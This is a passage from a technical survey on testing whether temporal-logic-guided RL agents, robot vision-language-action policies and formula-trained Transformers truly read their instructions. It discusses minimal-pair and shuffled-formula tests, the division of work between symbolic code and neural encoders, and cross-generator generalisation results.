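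Recent tests of LTL agents mostly change the size of the formula. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses deeper formulas and more parts joined by "and", and *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses more complex formulas than in training. Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents in Warehouse on conditions with up to two propositions joined by "and", then tested them on conditions with three. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have left an operator, or one of the positions it can take in a formula, out of an LTL agent's training.

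Warehouse would suit such a test. An experimenter could train StructLTL with conditions such as "crate and not vase" only as goals to reach, then test it with them as conditions to avoid. Training would already have covered the objects, the operators and the difference between reaching and avoiding, so only "not" inside a condition to avoid would be new.

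## Shuffled, edited and corrupted instructions

Held-out tests require training a new agent for every new question. Editing the formula at test time takes much less compute because the experimenter can reuse one trained agent. They keep its weights, the layout and the starting square fixed, change only the instruction, and compare what the agent does. León and colleagues' deceptive instructions were a test of this kind.

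### Edits that keep, change or destroy the meaning

Swapping the halves of "(eventually a) and (eventually b)" keeps the meaning, and so does writing "not not not a" for "not a". An agent that reads the whole formula should act the same after either edit, but so should any agent that reads only part of it, and a policy that ignores the formula always passes. These edits can therefore show only that an agent depends on something it should ignore, such as which letter comes first in the string.

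The edits that produce minimal pairs change the meaning. Swapping the letters turns "(not a) until b" into "(not b) until a", which exchanges the goal and the hazard. Rearranging "(eventually a) and (eventually b)" gives "eventually (a and eventually b)", which has the same symbols but requires a, then b.

Other edits, such as shuffling the string or removing the formula's operators, produce nonsense for which no behaviour is correct. If the agent still behaves as it did before the edit, it probably wasn't using whatever the edit destroyed.

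| Edit | Formula-blind tour | Set-of-symbols reader | Next-step reader | Position reader | Full reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the halves of an "and", or add a double negation | same | same | same | same | same |
| "(not a) until b" to "(not b) until a" | same | same | changes | changes | changes |
| a and b in any order to a, then b | same | same | changes | changes | changes |
| "(not vase) until region B" to "vase until region B" | same | same | changes | same | changes |
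| Shuffle the symbols, or delete all operators | same | same | no correct response | no correct response | no correct response |

None of these edits can show whether an agent reads the whole formula or only the next step. Testing that requires two formulas that differ only in a later stage, and an environment where that stage determines the correct first move, such as the two rooms with locking doors.

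Shuffling needs care, because some shuffles are valid formulas. In prefix notation, which puts each operator before its operands, "(not a) until b" becomes the string "until, not, a, b". Six of the 24 possible orders of these symbols are well-formed. One is the original, and another swaps a and b to give "(not b) until a". The other four, such as "a until (not b)", are true immediately if the agent starts on a square with neither a nor b. An average over all 24 would mix invalid strings with the original task, its swapped version and four trivial tasks, so the experimenter should parse each string first.

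A graph encoder takes a syntax tree as input, so it can't receive a shuffled string. The experimenter would have to shuffle the tree's labels instead, which can put a letter where an operator belongs.

### Scoring one minimal pair

In LetterWorld, two letters are never true together, so whichever of a and b the agent reaches first satisfies one of the formulas "(not a) until b" and "(not b) until a" and violates the other.

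| First letter reached | "(not a) until b" | "(not b) until a" |
|---|---|---|
| b | satisfied | violated |
| a | violated | satisfied |
| neither within the time limit | undecided | undecided |

The agent attempts each layout twice from the same square, once with each formula. A trajectory scores +1 if it satisfies the formula the agent received, −1 if it satisfies the other one, and 0 if it satisfies neither. The result is the average score over all attempts.

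A full reader that navigates perfectly scores 1. A policy that ignores the formula scores 0 on average, however well it navigates, because it loses with one formula whatever it gains with the other. The set-of-symbols reader also scores 0, since it goes to the nearer letter both times. The next-step and position readers score 1, so this pair can't distinguish them from a full reader.

Suppose two policies each attempt 100 layouts with each of two formulas. With "(not a) until b", both succeed 80 times by reaching b first, reach a first 10 times and reach neither 10 times. With "(not b) until a", one policy reaches a first 76 times and b first 14 times, so it scores (80 − 10 + 76 − 14) / 200 = 0.66. The other still reaches b first 80 times and a first 10 times, so it scores (80 − 10 + 10 − 80) / 200 = 0.

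For this pair the score equals the average total reward, because satisfying one formula means violating the other. Other pairs need the double check. For example, a trajectory that visits a and then b satisfies both the any-order formula "(eventually a) and (eventually b)" and the ordered formula "eventually (a and eventually b)", so it doesn't show which one the agent was following. Layouts are useful when b is so much nearer than a that visiting b first is faster. An agent that reads the whole formula should then visit b first under the any-order formula and a first under the ordered one. If an any-order episode ends after the agent visits b and then a, the ordered formula is still undecided, and the scorer must not count it as violated.

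### Edits that never reach the network

An agent may pass a rewording test because symbolic code removed the rewording before the network received it. In LTL2Action, the simplifier reduces "not not not a" to "not a" before the encoder runs. In StructLTL, Jackermeier and colleagues go further by building the network's input from minimal Boolean formulas on the automaton's transitions, so two equivalent formulas will often produce the same input.

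The remedy is to record the network's input after simplification and count only the edits that change that input. Switching off the simplifier would let more edits reach the network, but the network would also receive forms that were absent from its training, and might fail for that reason alone.

Progression can cause the opposite problem by restoring what the experimenter removed. Suppose the task is "eventually (red and eventually green)", and the experimenter shows the network the reversed order at the first step only. At the next step, the code progresses the original formula and supplies the correct order again, so the agent has received only one wrong instruction in an episode of up to 75 steps. In a proper test, the code progresses the edited formula throughout the episode, and a separate monitor checks the trajectory against the original.

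Progression is harder to use with shuffled formulas, because Vaezipoor and colleagues define it only for well-formed ones. The experimenter has to progress the intact formula and shuffle the result at every step. If the task is to reach red and then green, the shuffled string contains both colours until the agent reaches red, and only green afterwards. The policy's choice of goal can then depend on which symbols are present, whatever their order. A good score on shuffled multi-stage tasks would therefore be weak evidence about whether the agent needs the order of the symbols.

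### Tests on agents that receive formulas

No published study seems to have shuffled or garbled the formula given to a trained LTL agent, or scored the agent's trajectories against both formulas in a minimal pair. The closest test with temporal-logic instructions appears to be León and colleagues', which used deceptive instructions that were well-formed but wrong.

Two studies compare agents that receive the formula with agents that don't. One of them, *Encoding formulas as deep networks* (2020), includes a baseline that never receives the LTL formula and another that receives it as a string compressed into a single vector of 32 numbers. Each agent is trained separately, so the comparison measures how much the formula and its structure help an agent learn, not what a trained agent would do if someone changed its formula.

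The other study, *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gave a simulated quadcopter an English task, such as visiting regions in order, together with a formula in signal temporal logic. This logic adds numerical thresholds and time limits to LTL, so a formula can require the quadcopter to stay above a certain height for a certain period. The table gives the percentage of flights that satisfied the formula.

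| Test formulas | Policy without the formula | Logic-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 41.3 | 82.0 |
| Familiar structure, new numbers | 50.0 | 74.8 |
| New structure | 56.8 | 82.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their policy, Logic-VLA, responds to the structure and parameters of the formula and has not merely memorised the training formulas. The results on new formulas rule out simple memorisation. But besides access to the formula, Logic-VLA had extra training that the other policy lacked, on flights that satisfied formulas from the same generator and on pairs of satisfying and violating flights. That training could have taught it to fly in a way that satisfies many of the generator's formulas, whichever one it receives.

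To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could give the drone a formula meant for another flight, then check its path against both that formula and the original. If the policy merely flies in a generally compliant style, it should satisfy the formula it received no more often than the original.

### Robots with blank, reworded and garbled commands

Researchers have run many more tests of this kind on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an English command into robot movements. Much of this work uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm performs household tasks, grouped into four suites of ten.

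In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with slightly different starting positions. They replaced the command to put the salad dressing in a basket with strings such as "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements as before. They demonstrated this on selected examples, without success rates.

They also combined two tasks in one command. The robot could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but it consistently failed when told to do both in that order. In an LTL agent, progression or the automaton would have split this task into its two steps. The robot had to split it itself, although the longer sequence of movements may also have made the task harder.

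*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten robot policies on commands reworded by a language model. Success fell by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest decline among seven kinds of change. A small decline could mean that a policy understands the new wording or that it ignores the wording altogether.

Two further tests favoured the second explanation. With a blank command, the policy OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO-Object, the suite where the robot has to pick up a particular object. Fei and colleagues then changed the requested object to another in the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, so that the two commands formed a minimal pair in English. They changed the success criterion to match. Success fell to nearly zero, and the robots still tended to go for the original object. Without that second observation, the low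 success rate could have meant that the robots were confused.

But the conclusion that these policies ignore language is too broad. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two policies, π0 and π0.5, on all four suites. The table gives success rates in per cent for LIBERO-Object and for LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share the same scene.

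| Command | π0, Object | π0, Goal | π0.5, Object | π0.5, Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8 | 95.8 | 98.4 | 97.2 |
| Words in random order | 97.4 | 91.6 | 98.8 | 94.8 |
| Each word masked with probability 0.8 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 63.2 | 24.6 |
| Blank | 41.2 | 4.6 | 51.8 | 11.4 |

In LIBERO-Goal, a policy without the command can do little better than guess among ten tasks, and both policies fell to about that level, so they were clearly using the words. Like a set-of-symbols reader, they hardly used word order, and they had no reason to, because the vocabulary of each command is enough to tell the ten tasks apart.

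Tests with reworded commands support the same reading. Zhan and colleagues replaced object names in LIBERO-Goal with descriptions, so that a wine bottle became a sealed container for grape-based drinks. The success rate of π0 fell to 7.4 per cent, although the commands still made sense. The same policy coped with scrambled commands, which is the reverse of what one would expect if it understood English.

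The masked commands show why failure on nonsense is hard to interpret. On LIBERO-Object, π0 scored 13.6 per cent when most of the words in a command were masked and 41.2 per cent when the command was blank. Missing information can't explain the gap, because a masked command contains at least as much information as a blank one. More likely, strings full of mask symbols were unlike anything in training and disrupted the policy.

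Even with blank commands, the original π0 lost more than half its successes partly because the input was unfamiliar. Zhan and colleagues also built versions of the policies that compute their actions with and without the command and amplify the difference. With blank commands, these versions succeeded on 95.4 and 99.4 per cent of LIBERO-Object attempts. A blank command leaves no difference to amplify, so the improvement presumably comes from how these versions were trained. Their success rates show that the scene alone is enough to identify the task in this suite.

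It is also hard to interpret an LTL agent's failure when the operators are removed from its formula. The agent may have relied on their meaning, or the encoder may have produced a vector that the policy had never encountered. A well-formed minimal pair avoids this ambiguity when both formulas come from the training distribution, as "(not a) until b" and "(not b) until a" do.

Later robot policies score higher on the LIBERO-Plus language tests. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9 per cent and *ΔWAM* (2026) 91.2 per cent, compared with 81.0 per cent for the best of the ten policies that Fei and colleagues first tested. *RoboSeed* cautions that its results don't demonstrate understanding of all language variations. A policy can complete LIBERO-Object without any command, so part of such a score may not depend on reading the command. *LangGap* (2026) argues that no established manipulation benchmark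 forces a policy to rely on language. It also cites an audit of training data in which fewer than 2 per cent of instructions were linguistically unique.

LTL agents are less exposed to this shortcut. LetterWorld's layout is random and unrelated to the letters the formula will name, so the agent can't infer its task from the scene as a robot can in LIBERO-Object.

### What earlier work on word order adds

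The suspicion that a model might solve a benchmark without using the structure of its commands predates these robots. gSCAN, a grid-world successor to the SCAN navigation commands, gives instructions such as "walk to the red square cautiously". In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) observed that every gSCAN command follows the same template, so its words identify the task in any order. A model that ignores word order could therefore in principle solve the benchmark. They inferred this from the template and did not run a shuffling experiment.

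They also examined a gSCAN test meant to measure composition, in which "yellow square" is a new combination of familiar words. The model needed both words to find the target in only 62.7 per cent of the examples. In the rest, the colour or the shape alone was enough.

Their own benchmark, ReaSCAN, adds relative clauses to the commands and fills the grid with wrong objects chosen to mislead. Some of these are the objects a model would select if it attached the right adjectives to the wrong nouns. On commands with two relative clauses, an older model scored 89.8 per cent when the extra objects were random and 52.8 per cent when they were chosen to mislead. A newer graph-based model scored 98.0 and 96.9 per cent respectively. *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022), which covers both benchmarks, also describes ReaSCAN's commands as much more complicated than gSCAN's.

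In a test with LTL formulas, a hazard on the shortest path to the goal serves the same purpose as these wrong objects, since it gives an agent that reads only part of the formula a chance to make a mistake.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues ran the shuffling experiment on text in *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021). They used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They made 100 scrambled versions of each sentence pair, moving every word from its original position. For 98.7 per cent of the pairs, the language model RoBERTa gave the right answer to at least one version.

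That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with 100 attempts and three possible answers, random guessing would almost always be right at least once. A better measure is RoBERTa's accuracy on scrambled versions of the pairs it had originally judged correctly, which was 70.7 per cent, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

Sinha and colleagues compared models' answers on scrambled sentences with those expected from three hypothetical models. One would treat scrambled sentences as meaningless and always answer "neither", another would guess, and a third would consider only which words occurred. Scrambling would never change the third model's answer, right or wrong. RoBERTa came closest to the third, but when it got the original wrong, it still got 38.3 per cent of the scrambled versions right, so it was using more than which words occurred. It is just as useful to work out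 such predictions before testing agents on formulas.

They also reduced the problem, at least by their own measure, by training RoBERTa to be uncertain about scrambled text. Afterwards, only 32.8 per cent of pairs had a scrambled version that the model answered correctly, while accuracy on normal text stayed at about 91 per cent. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, trained models to label scrambled sentences as invalid, which also made them more sensitive to order. Neither kind of training guarantees that a model uses order to work out meaning. An LTL agent could learn to reject malformed formulas and still confuse "(not a) until b" with "(not b) until a".

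LTL formulas are better material for these tests than English sentences. A scrambled English sentence often remains intelligible because only one arrangement of its words is plausible. For example, a sentence is much more likely to place a boat near a restaurant than a restaurant near a boat. In a formula, avoiding a on the way to b is no more plausible than avoiding b on the way to a, so plausibility can't help a reader restore the order.

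Software can also decide exactly whether two LTL formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, it can produce a sequence of events that satisfies one and violates the other, and the experimenter can build a layout around that sequence. Whether a rewritten natural-language command keeps its meaning is a matter of judgement, and Fei and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both left the rewriting to language models.

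## What the symbolic code and the encoder contribute

When an LTL agent acts correctly on a new formula, the hand-written code, the trained network, or both may have interpreted it. The six methods in the JAXOLOTL suite divide this work very differently, so two methods can get the same score even if their networks learned different things.

### What each network receives

Take the instruction "avoid a until you reach b, then reach c" in LetterWorld:

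(not a) until (b and eventually c).

The table shows what each network receives about this task at the first step, based on the descriptions in JAXOLOTL.

| Method | Input about the task | What training still has to teach |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the formula's syntax tree | what "not", "until", "and" and "eventually" demand |
| GCRL-LTL | the goal b | how to get to b |
| DeepLTL | reach {b}, avoid {a}; then reach {c}, avoid nothing | what the two slots mean, and how later steps matter |
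| GenZ-LTL | a map with b marked "reach" and a marked "avoid" | how to get to one mark and keep off the other |
| SemLTL | numbers for the effect of each letter on the formula | what the numbers imply for action |
| StructLTL | the same two steps as DeepLTL, as Boolean formulas | what the slots mean, and what "not", "and" and "or" mean inside them |

GCRL-LTL's policy learns to reach one proposition at a time, so it receives b and nothing about the hazard, a. If the policy's value estimate for reaching a is high enough, the code removes the action the policy would take to get there. The agent can therefore obey "not a" even though its network has never received "not" as an input. This method needs a discrete set of actions, and it doesn't extend to the more complex hazards in Warehouse.

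SemLTL's code measures how close a formula is to being satisfied, which Abate and colleagues call trueness. The code replaces each temporal part of the formula with a variable and calculates the share of possible true-or-false assignments that satisfy the result. "Eventually red, and eventually always yellow" becomes "x and y", which one assignment in four satisfies, so its trueness is 0.25. After a visit to red, only "eventually always yellow" is left, with a trueness of 0.5, so the network receives +0.25 for red.

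By the same definition, "(not a) until b" has a trueness of 0.5. Reaching b makes it true (1) and reaching a makes it false (0), so the network receives +0.5 for b, −0.5 for a and 0 for every other letter. The code has therefore computed the effects of "not" and "until" before the network receives its input. Trueness is only an approximate measure, though. For example, "eventually red, and always not red" has a trueness of 0.25 although nothing can satisfy it.

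StructLTL's network receives "not" in its input, but that "not" doesn't always come from the original instruction. Suppose four combinations of propositions would advance the automaton: a alone, a with b, a with d, and a with both b and d. DeepLTL has a separate learned vector for each combination and pools the four vectors. For StructLTL, Jackermeier and colleagues instead use the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying digital circuits, to find the shortest equivalent condition. If c is the only other proposition, that condition is "a and not c".

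The input the network receives can differ considerably from the original formula. In the Warehouse formula "(not door) until (region A and ((not vase) until region B))", the first "not" should disappear, because the door goes into the slot for things to avoid. The first goal should become "region A and not vase", since arriving in region A with a vase doesn't start the second stage. The code also splits any goal that contains "or" into separate sequences and chooses between them by value estimate, so the network never has to interpret "or" in a goal, though it does receive "or" between hazards.

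### One instruction through two systems

LTL2Action turns the example formula into a tree of seven nodes. Nothing in the tree marks *a* as a hazard. When the agent steps on *a* during training, progression turns the formula into "false" and the agent receives −1. The network has to learn from such rewards what a "not" to the left of an "until" requires.

When the agent reaches b, progression and the simplifier reduce the formula to "eventually c", so the letter a no longer appears in the input. The network had to learn that a was forbidden, but the code determined when the ban ended.

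GenZ-LTL's code builds the automaton and finds that b advances it and a leads to failure, which gives the subgoal "reach b, avoid a". The code then reduces the observation to what matters for that subgoal, a step Guo and colleagues call observation reduction. In LetterWorld, it replaces the separate layers for the 12 letters with one layer that marks the two b squares as "reach" and the two a squares as "avoid". This removes the other letters, including c, from the observation. Once the agent reaches b, the code marks the c squares as "reach" and removes the marks from the a squares.

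GenZ-LTL's network receives a map with the goal and hazards marked, without the formula's letters or operators. If the experimenter swaps a and b in the instruction, the marks swap too. GenZ-LTL could therefore get a perfect score on the minimal pair "(not a) until b" and "(not b) until a" even though its network cannot read either formula. The training algorithm also treats the two marks differently from the start. Reaching the goal earns a reward, while avoiding hazards is a constraint with its own cost estimate.

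The division of labour matters most when an operator is new to the network. Three of the ten finite LetterWorld tasks in JAXOLOTL contain "always", as in

always not (k or l), and eventually (a and eventually (e and eventually (i and eventually d))).

LTL2Action's training formulas apparently contained no "always", since a formula containing it can never progress to "true" and earn the reward. LTL2Action's average success rate was 1 per cent on these three tasks and 59 per cent on the other seven. DeepLTL averaged 68 per cent on the three and 96 per cent on the seven. DeepLTL's network never receives "always", because the automaton turns the forbidden letters into things to avoid at each step.

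The three tasks are harder for DeepLTL too, so the unfamiliar operator may not explain all of LTL2Action's failures. But LTL2Action succeeded 90 per cent of the time on a chain of eight goals without hazards, compared with 2 per cent on the four-goal task above, so the length of the task is not the problem. A useful follow-up would replace "always" with an "until" that forbids k and l at each stage, and test whether the trained agent succeeds more often.

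### Taking observation reduction away

To measure how much observation reduction contributes, Jackermeier and colleagues also trained GenZ-LTL without it, giving the network the full observation and a code for the current subgoal. The table shows success rates on finite tasks, averaged over ten training runs.

| Environment | With reduction | Without reduction |
|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 99% | 93% |
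| ZoneEnv | 100% | 96% |
| Robot arm | 100% | 45% |
| Warehouse | not applicable | 84% |

Reduction has a small effect in the first two environments and a very large one on the robot arm, where the 95 per cent confidence interval without reduction runs from about 23 to 67 per cent. On endless tasks, the arm completed 35.0 cycles with reduction and 5.1 without.

In both versions, the code parses the formula and determines what to reach and what to avoid. Without reduction, the network also has to learn which part of the observation belongs to each colour, a problem known as grounding. The lower scores therefore show how much grounding the code had been doing, and aren't evidence that the network handles operators badly.

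If any one colour can be the goal and any set of the others can be hazards, ZoneEnv's four colours allow 32 subgoals and the arm's eight allow 1,024. The arm is also harder to control and moves in three dimensions, so the number of subgoals may not be the main reason for the difference.

Reduction works only if the observation divides into matching parts, one for each proposition, such as a separate lidar reading for each colour. It also needs a hand-written rule for combining several hazards, which in ZoneEnv takes the strongest hazard signal in each direction. Warehouse doesn't meet these requirements, so GenZ-LTL can run there only without reduction.

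A network can learn the grounding on the arm without this help. StructLTL succeeded 94 per cent of the time there with the full observation. Unlike GenZ-LTL, it trains on a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks, which may have helped, but a curriculum isn't enough by itself, since DeepLTL also has one and reached only 51 per cent.

### More propositions, same test

Jackermeier and colleagues then trained each method on versions of the arm environment with more and more colours. The test formulas stayed the same and named only the first eight colours, so they did not become harder to read.

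As the number of colours increased, every method got worse except GenZ-LTL with observation reduction, which was unaffected. GenZ-LTL without reduction and GCRL-LTL had lost most of their success by 11 colours. StructLTL was the best of the methods without reduction up to nine colours, then declined sharply.

Jackermeier and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to grounding, because the network must learn to find each new colour in a more crowded observation. GCRL-LTL's results support this. Its policy has only 11 possible goals with 11 colours, so rapid growth in the number of goal-and-hazard combinations can't be the cause. Methods that receive the full task must also handle a number of possible sequences that grows exponentially with the number of propositions.

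These results are a reason for caution in using success rates to measure reading, because an agent can get worse at following a formula when neither the formula nor the code that processes it has changed.

### Comparing encoders

The encoder is the part of the network that turns the task input into a vector. StructLTL's encoder follows the structure of a Boolean condition written as alternatives joined by "or", each made up of propositions joined by "and". Each proposition has a learned vector e. The encoder computes

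z = f_or( Σᵢ f_and( Σⱼ Π(eᵢⱼ) ) ),

where i runs over the alternatives and j over the propositions in each. Π leaves a plain proposition's vector unchanged and applies a learned linear transform to a negated one. The functions f_and and f_or are also learned. All propositions share the same transform for "not", so training on "not vase" also adjusts how the network encodes "not crate".

Jackermeier and colleagues replaced this encoder with two alternatives and kept the rest of the system, including the attention mechanism that combines the steps. One read each condition as a flat string of symbols, and the other was a graph network that read the condition's syntax tree. They plotted average success on finite Warehouse tasks during training but didn't list final scores. The logical encoder reached high success rates. The string encoder had some success but didn't learn useful representations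 of the more complex conditions later in the curriculum. The graph encoder learned quickly at first, then became unstable.

An earlier version of the system, LTL-GNN, used a similar graph encoder successfully. Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) tested it in ChessWorld, where the agent moves as a white king among black pieces. The proposition "queen" is true on the queen's square and on every square she attacks, so several propositions are often true at once. On one group of finite tasks, LTL-GNN succeeded 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68.8 per cent for DeepLTL and 51.7 per cent for DeepLTL with a Transformer encoder.

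The results on endless ChessWorld tasks suggest that some of these differences come from unreliable training. On one group of these tasks, DeepLTL's success rate was 40.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 49.0 points over five runs, as it would be if two runs always succeeded and three never did. LTL-GNN's 86.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28.0, fits four perfect runs and one at 30 per cent. If the runs did split this way, the better encoder mainly made training more likely to succeed at all.

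On finite tasks, SemLTL and LTL2Action track the same progressed formula and, according to Abate and colleagues, differ only in how they embed it. On a set of established LetterWorld tasks, SemLTL succeeded 98 per cent of the time and LTL2Action 67 per cent. On larger formulas that forbid one letter throughout, the figures were 91 and 12 per cent. However, SemLTL's embedding contains results that LTL2Action's network would have to learn to compute, so the gap can't be credited to a better learned encoder.

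In Logic-VLA, a dedicated formula encoder did only slightly better than a text prompt. On formulas with a familiar structure and new numbers, Wang and colleagues' quadcopter satisfied the formula on 74.8 per cent of flights with the encoder and 70.1 per cent with the text prompt.

Building the formula's structure into the network predates all of these systems. In *Encoding formulas as deep networks* (2020), Yen-Ling Kuo, Boris Katz and Andrei Barbu assembled a network for each formula by connecting smaller recurrent networks according to the formula's parse. A new formula used the same trained parts in a new arrangement. The system did not use progression to update the task, so the networks' memory had to keep track of what the agent had already done. Later researchers considered this a weakness because the right action for the same formula and observation changes as the agent makes progress,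 and that dependence is difficult to learn.

### When a better encoder shows composition

A new encoder can raise an agent's score without representing the formula's meaning. It may make training more stable, or give more distinct vectors to formulas that require different actions. A lookup table with one well-separated vector for each training condition could also score highly on those conditions, although it would contain nothing corresponding to "and" or "not".

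Conditions that the encoder has to build from familiar parts provide more informative evidence. Two of Jackermeier and colleagues' experiments with StructLTL include the same Warehouse task, in which the robot has to be in region B with both a crate and a vase, then stay there until it has put both down. In the main experiment, training included conditions with up to three propositions joined by "and". In the other, the limit was two, so "vase and crate and region B" was new. The table gives the success rates on this task.

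| Method | Trained on up to three | Trained on up to two |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLTL | 58% | 11% |
| GenZ-LTL without reduction | 78% | 65% |
| StructLTL | 97% | 89% |

The task is identical in both columns, so its difficulty can't explain the declines. Only DeepLTL's decline is clearly larger than the uncertainty in the results. DeepLTL has one vector for the combination of vase, crate and region B. With the lower limit, training adjusts that vector only as part of larger sets, such as all the combinations that satisfy "vase and crate". StructLTL builds its representation of the new condition from three vectors it has already learned to use.

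This is good evidence that StructLTL's policy can combine familiar propositions in a new conjunction. But "and" is an easy operator to get right, because the policy can succeed by making every listed proposition true. "Not" would be a harder test. An experimenter could leave "not crate" out of training, train the shared transform on other negated propositions, and then ask for "region B and not crate". If an encoder with the shared transform did much better than one with a separate vector for each negated proposition, that would suggest that the transform had learned something general about negation. Jackermeier and colleagues replaced the whole encoder in their ablation, so it doesn't isolate the transform's effect.

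### Crediting the system or the policy

One view is that a system that follows new formulas correctly is compositional, whichever part interprets them. Someone who tells a robot to avoid a until it reaches b cares that it stays off a, not whether an automaton or a neural network interprets "until". Leaving the interpretation to symbolic code is often better engineering. Jackermeier and colleagues say LTL2Action's main drawback is that its policy has to learn what the temporal operators mean. The translator from formulas to automata even has the structured representations that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

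The opposing view is that the system may deserve this description but the learned policy does not. A known procedure converts any LTL formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying the formula. The translator's ability to handle new formulas is therefore a mathematical result and needs no experiment. When GenZ-LTL succeeds on an unfamiliar formula, this shows that its code chose suitable marks and that its policy can reach one set of marks while avoiding another. It provides no evidence that training taught the network anything about "until".

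The distinction also matters for predicting failures. Abate and colleagues tested DeepLTL on LetterWorld formulas whose automata had 233 states on average. It failed to choose a single action within 600 seconds, because its code has to build the whole automaton and list every accepting path before the policy can act. That result doesn't measure how well the policy would have followed the sequences. SemLTL builds automaton states only as it needs them, about five per episode on these tasks, and succeeded 99 per cent of the time. Conversely, GenZ-LTL's loss of performance on the arm without observation reduction came from the network, since the code still processed the formula the same way.

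The boundary between code and policy isn't always clear, because some designs build logical structure into the policy itself. StructLTL uses one negation transform for all propositions, and Kuo, Katz and Barbu used the parse to connect their trained networks. We can still test each operator by asking whether the agent could behave correctly if the network hadn't learned what that operator requires. A GenZ-LTL agent could do so for "until", because the code has already removed the operator. A StructLTL agent generally couldn't do so for "and" within a condition, because the network has to make all the joined propositions true.

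To decide whether a trained agent reads its formula, it is more useful to look at what the network learned than at what the whole system can do. The policy in GCRL-LTL receives only a goal, but judged as a whole system, GCRL-LTL would get as much credit for understanding "not" as a network that had learned the operator from experience. A claim about learning has to specify which operator reached the network, in which positions, and which of its uses were missing from training.

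## Networks trained on formulas without an environment

An agent that violates a formula may have misread it, steered badly or explored too little during training. A network that only answers questions about formulas does not act in an environment, so researchers can trace its mistakes to how it processes the formula. In most of these studies, the network also receives the logical operators directly, without progression or an automaton processing them first.

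### Writing a trace that satisfies a formula

Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks*, trained a Transformer to write a trace that satisfies a given LTL formula. A trace lists which propositions must be true or false at each step, and ends in a part that repeats forever. A solver built on Spot supplied one correct trace for each training formula.

Most formulas have many correct traces. On new formulas from the same source, the network produced a correct trace 96.8 per cent of the time but the solver's exact trace only 69.1 per cent of the time. The network had therefore learned to do more than copy the solver's choices.

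A second network, trained on random formulas of up to 35 symbols, was correct 98.5 per cent of the time on formulas up to that length and 92.2 per cent of the time on formulas of 35 to 50 symbols. Accuracy on the longer formulas dropped considerably when the network was given each symbol's ordinary position in the string instead of its position in the syntax tree.

Hahn and colleagues conclude that their networks learned the meaning of LTL rather than the habits of the generator. By "generator" they mean the solver, but a different program sampled the formulas. A network that doesn't depend on the solver's habits can still rely on regularities in the sampled formulas. Testing for this requires formulas from a different sampler.

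Hahn and colleagues also ran such a test. One sampler combined up to eight patterns common in verification, and the other built random formulas of matching size and vocabulary.

| Trained on | Tested on | Correct | Identical to solver's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Patterns | 96.8% | 69.1% |
| Random formulas | Patterns | 24.7% | 1.0% |
| Patterns | Random formulas | 38.5% | 0.5% |

They emphasise that almost none of the correct traces in the last two rows match the solver's. The fall in correct answers is at least as important. The first two rows use the same kind of test formula, so the difficulty of the test can't explain the gap of 72 percentage points between them.

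The network trained on random formulas solved 81.8 per cent of the patterns one at a time, so it had learned something about them. If it succeeded at that rate on each pattern independently, it would satisfy seven together about 25 per cent of the time. The comparison is only rough, since the patterns share propositions, but it suggests that the network could often satisfy the patterns separately and still fail on the combination.

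Some of the correct answers may also be due to luck, because an easily satisfied formula accepts many traces. One way to estimate how many would be to check each formula against the trace that the network wrote for a different formula.

Hand-written formulas exposed a more specific weakness. Most of the networks could solve "(a until b) and (a until not b)", but all of them failed on a version with four overlapping parts:

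(a until (b and c)) and (a until (b and not c)) and (a until (not b and c)) and (a until (not b and not c)).

All four combinations of b and c have to occur, and a has to hold until the last of them does. A trace can satisfy this in four steps. One network wrote a trace with b and c both true, then both false, then both true again, and left everything after that open, so the two combinations in which only one of them is true were missing. An agent's failed episode rarely shows so precisely which part of the formula the agent misread, and the generators usually used for agents never produce an "until" of this kind.

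### A network that counts rules

A sharper cross-generator test uses ordinary logic without time. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) gave the early language model BERT a list of facts and a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C", and had it decide whether a given statement followed. The number of reasoning steps required, called the depth, ranged from 0 to 6.

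Two samplers generate the problems. The rules-first sampler draws facts and rules at random and then works out what follows from them. The answers-first sampler randomly decides which statements are true and then draws facts and rules consistent with that. Each sampler can produce every problem in the space. The table shows BERT's accuracy at four depths.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
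|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT is large enough to solve every problem by setting its weights by hand. Training on both samplers did not fix the failure. BERT then did well on both, but its accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2 per cent when a small change to the answers-first sampler gave statements more alternative proofs. Guessing would get 50 per cent.

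One cause was the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable statements. In the rules-first data, the statement was provable in 49.9 per cent of problems with 38 rules and 92.7 per cent of those with 80, so a network could often answer correctly just by counting the rules.

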